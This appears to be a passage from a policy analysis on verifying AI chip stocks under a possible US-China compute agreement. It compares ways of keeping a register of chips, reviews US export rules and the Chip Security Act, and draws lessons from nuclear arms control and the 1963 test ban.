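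Rerunning classified work would be much harder to accept. An army could reasonably refuse until its own experts and its rivals' experts had tried to break the system on an unclassified cluster. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until research makes substantial progress, and they recommend pilot programs and deliberate attacks on the proposed systems. The trials should include reinforcement learning and use far more than four chips.

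Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the private allowance shrinks to four servers, and slow links would delay a violation by less than two weeks. An army with 100,000 chips would then have to accept several intrusive checks at once or keep nearly all of its chips switched off.

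## Who would keep the register and how states could start one

Armed forces will care who holds the register at least as much as what goes into it. Nuclear arms control offers precedents for three arrangements. An international body could hold the register, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. The United States and China could exchange entries only with each other, as Washington and Moscow did under START. Each country could also keep its own list while the other checked it from outside. Baker notes that under some nuclear agreements, Washington and Moscow tracked each other's weapons only by satellite and, presumably, through spies.

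### Three possible keepers

| | International technical body | US-China exchange | National registers checked by intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees defence entries | Cleared staff from several countries | A few officials on the other side | Nobody abroad |
| Penalty for a leak | Dismissal, and prosecution if the body lifts immunity | Prosecution at home, and the other side may stop sharing | Prosecution at home |
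| If figures conflict | Inspectors investigate and a council decides | A joint commission discusses it, and both sides must agree | No common procedure |

Suppose the Chinese army declares 60,000 H100-equivalents, but American intelligence believes it has 90,000. With an international body, the United States could give its evidence to inspectors confidentially, as intelligence agencies already do with the IAEA. The inspectors could compare the army's figure with factory records and ask to visit a site, without the United States having to accuse China publicly. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, however, China would sit on the Executive Council that decides the case. Scher and colleagues want a small council because it can change the rules quickly.

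A leak also becomes more likely as more people can read the register. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex lets the head of its inspectorate discipline staff who leak and, after a serious breach, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. These penalties would not deter a government from planting a spy among the inspectors, because it would be unlikely to prosecute its own agent. Limiting who can open the defence entries is therefore more important than punishing leaks.

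In a direct exchange, far fewer people would see those entries, and each side would hold the other's secrets, so a leak would invite retaliation. But no third party could settle a dispute. In START's joint commission for compliance disputes, neither side could outvote the other. If the Chinese delegation insisted on 60,000, the Americans could only keep arguing, respond in some other way or withdraw. The exchange would also miss chips in third countries, where American companies build data centers and Chinese companies rent computing power. Scher and colleagues expect a US-China halt without worldwide enforcement to last only until the next developer caught up, probably a couple of years.

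National registers would be the easiest to start but also the weakest. Satellites could count missile silos, but they struggle with data centers below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If an American official disputed the figure of 60,000, the United States might have to reveal how it knew better, and China would not have to answer. The registers would still be worth making, especially if each government sealed its register cryptographically so that it could not change the entries later.

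Negotiators could also combine the three. The technical body would hold company entries and national totals, while the United States and China would exchange their defence entries directly and keep using their own intelligence. The draft by Scher and colleagues already makes special provision for independent American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. Smaller states with military clusters could submit sealed entries to the technical body.

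### Starting with a weaker register

Governments can begin before they settle all of this. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all came after weaker ones. Nonproliferation inspections began with research reactors and grew to cover all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where more was at stake. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete verification system for AI, backed by legal powers that let governments close its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

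Baker looked back from systems that became strong, so the finding does not show how often weak systems grow. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, still has no standing verification system (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Growth may also take a scare. Iraq's near success in building a nuclear weapon led policymakers to greatly strengthen nuclear inspections.

Scher and colleagues also describe, in Appendix C of their paper, gradual steps from the present situation to the full agreement. A register could grow in a similar way. Each government would first order its ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies to list their AI chips, without showing the list to anyone abroad. It would then voluntarily disclose its national total, including state-held chips. Next, the United States and China could exchange confidential entries for sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, many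 of which the other side can probably find anyway. Finally, states would make binding declarations of every covered cluster and accept inspections.

The voluntary statement would prove little, since a government could leave out an army cluster without breaking any rule. The internal inventory would be more useful, even if talks did not start for years. A 5 percent error in reconstructing the world's stock from old invoices would leave inspectors uncertain about a million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, but about 10 million of the 200 million assumed in the Plan A scenario for the start of 2029.

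A staged approach takes time, though, and Scher and colleagues warn that the longer states wait to make an agreement, the more likely AI hardware is to spread and the chip supply chain to become less concentrated. Both changes would make chips harder to count. They want governments to have detailed measures ready when leaders decide to act.

### Records that already exist

The United States already collects some of the data a register would need, but for the purpose of keeping chips away from China. The newest source of this data is an export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) says the rule should stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on chip shipments.

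Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million on a scale where an H100 scores 15,824, or about 760 H100s. That is 47 times the draft treaty's threshold for a covered cluster, and enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

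The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It exempts qualifying American-owned customers there, but exporters must report those sales. Inspectors could use the licence files and reports to estimate how many chips entered those countries, some of which are known smuggling routes.

The files would have large gaps elsewhere. The new rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. Foreign armies and ministries appear in the files only if their purchases need a licence, and chips that an American agency buys at home do not appear. The remote-access control refers to companies, so it is unclear whether it covers a Chinese ministry that rents chips directly.

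The Chip Security Act would produce something closer to a register, but it was not law as of 5 December 2026. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Huizenga, a Michigan congressman, then offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate's remained stalled, according to the trade news site MeriTalk.

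The obstacles in the Senate now seem to be clearing. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that three of them will go into the defence bill, though negotiators had not yet released the text. The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, since Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it in November as one of three under consideration.

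Huizenga's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-center AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be a periodic audit, a trusted company's statement that it can account for all its chips, or a remote check of the chip's location.

The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user. This clause matters most for a register, but it is optional. Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits having no legal experience, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. That seems right, since inspectors would otherwise have to trace the same chips through years of resale. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random,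 which would give owners time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

The bill does not exempt foreign governments, so a ministry abroad that bought American chips would normally have to accept a mechanism, though the Commerce Department could set different requirements for different buyers. The bill does not apply to chips inside the United States, whoever owns them. The resulting record could therefore list an allied army's cluster but none of the Pentagon's domestic ones, and it would include few if any of the Huawei chips in China. Beijing would have no reason to accept such a one-sided list as a shared register.

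The chip industry and its own engineers also appear to disagree about whether location checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him they could track the chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Even if Nvidia can track the chips, remote checks would not reach classified sites that have no outside connection.

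A register could not rely on American records to count China's chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply. The register would need output and delivery figures from Chinese factories, which Beijing would have to decide to share. The government purchasing records that C4ADS searched could not replace those figures.

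### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gave a more hopeful account, in which the two countries were taking a more pragmatic approach to AI.

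AI was more prominent in September at the White House, where Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

They met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different commitments. Either would go further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes as covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

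Bessent's account did not mention verification, chip counts or limits on training. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. A register would not help enforce it, because a count of chips cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. The safety channel is a more promising place to start a register, since officials could use it to agree on routine but necessary details such as which chips to count.

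A halt still looks distant. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up that lead and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Before the September meeting, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against relying on the two leaders to slow AI. It also advised against ruling out that they would, because fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

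### The warning from the 1963 test ban

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, thinks better monitoring technology will not be enough to produce an agreement. His main example comes from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

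Other disagreements remained, but Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the two countries settled for the partial treaty, which did not cover the tests that needed intrusive inspection. A comprehensive ban opened for signature only in 1996 and has still not entered into force.

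A chip agreement could leave out defence sites, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests. Company data centers are comparatively easy to count, so negotiators in a hurry might cover those and leave the army's clusters for later.

Daley describes a cycle that would push them in that direction. A state that fears spying restricts access. The restrictions leave more uncertainty about compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks, and these revive the fear of spying. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions, and opponents chose the most alarming ones. An opponent of a chip agreement could likewise cite the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 1.6 million H100-equivalents,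 and insist on searches that no army would allow.

If a chip agreement left out defence sites at first, the national accounts would still show roughly how many chips were exempt. This gives chip negotiators an advantage over those of 1963, when nobody could use factory records to learn how many underground tests had taken place. Negotiators could set a date, or a number of chips, at which the exemption would end.

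Daley also sees room for a weaker bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting their size. Both could want this if each feared a surprise more than it valued secrecy. A country that expected to gain a lasting, decisive lead would refuse. A jointly governed secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories, so even this bargain would need something like a register.

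Daley suggests that a panel of cleared or jointly trusted experts settle disputed figures, publishing their conclusions and the remaining uncertainty but keeping their methods secret. He also wants joint tests before negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods later used to verify the comprehensive nuclear test ban. AI is moving too fast to wait that long, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially. American and Chinese teams could start by counting the chips in the same commercial data center, first from its records and then in person, and comparing their totals.
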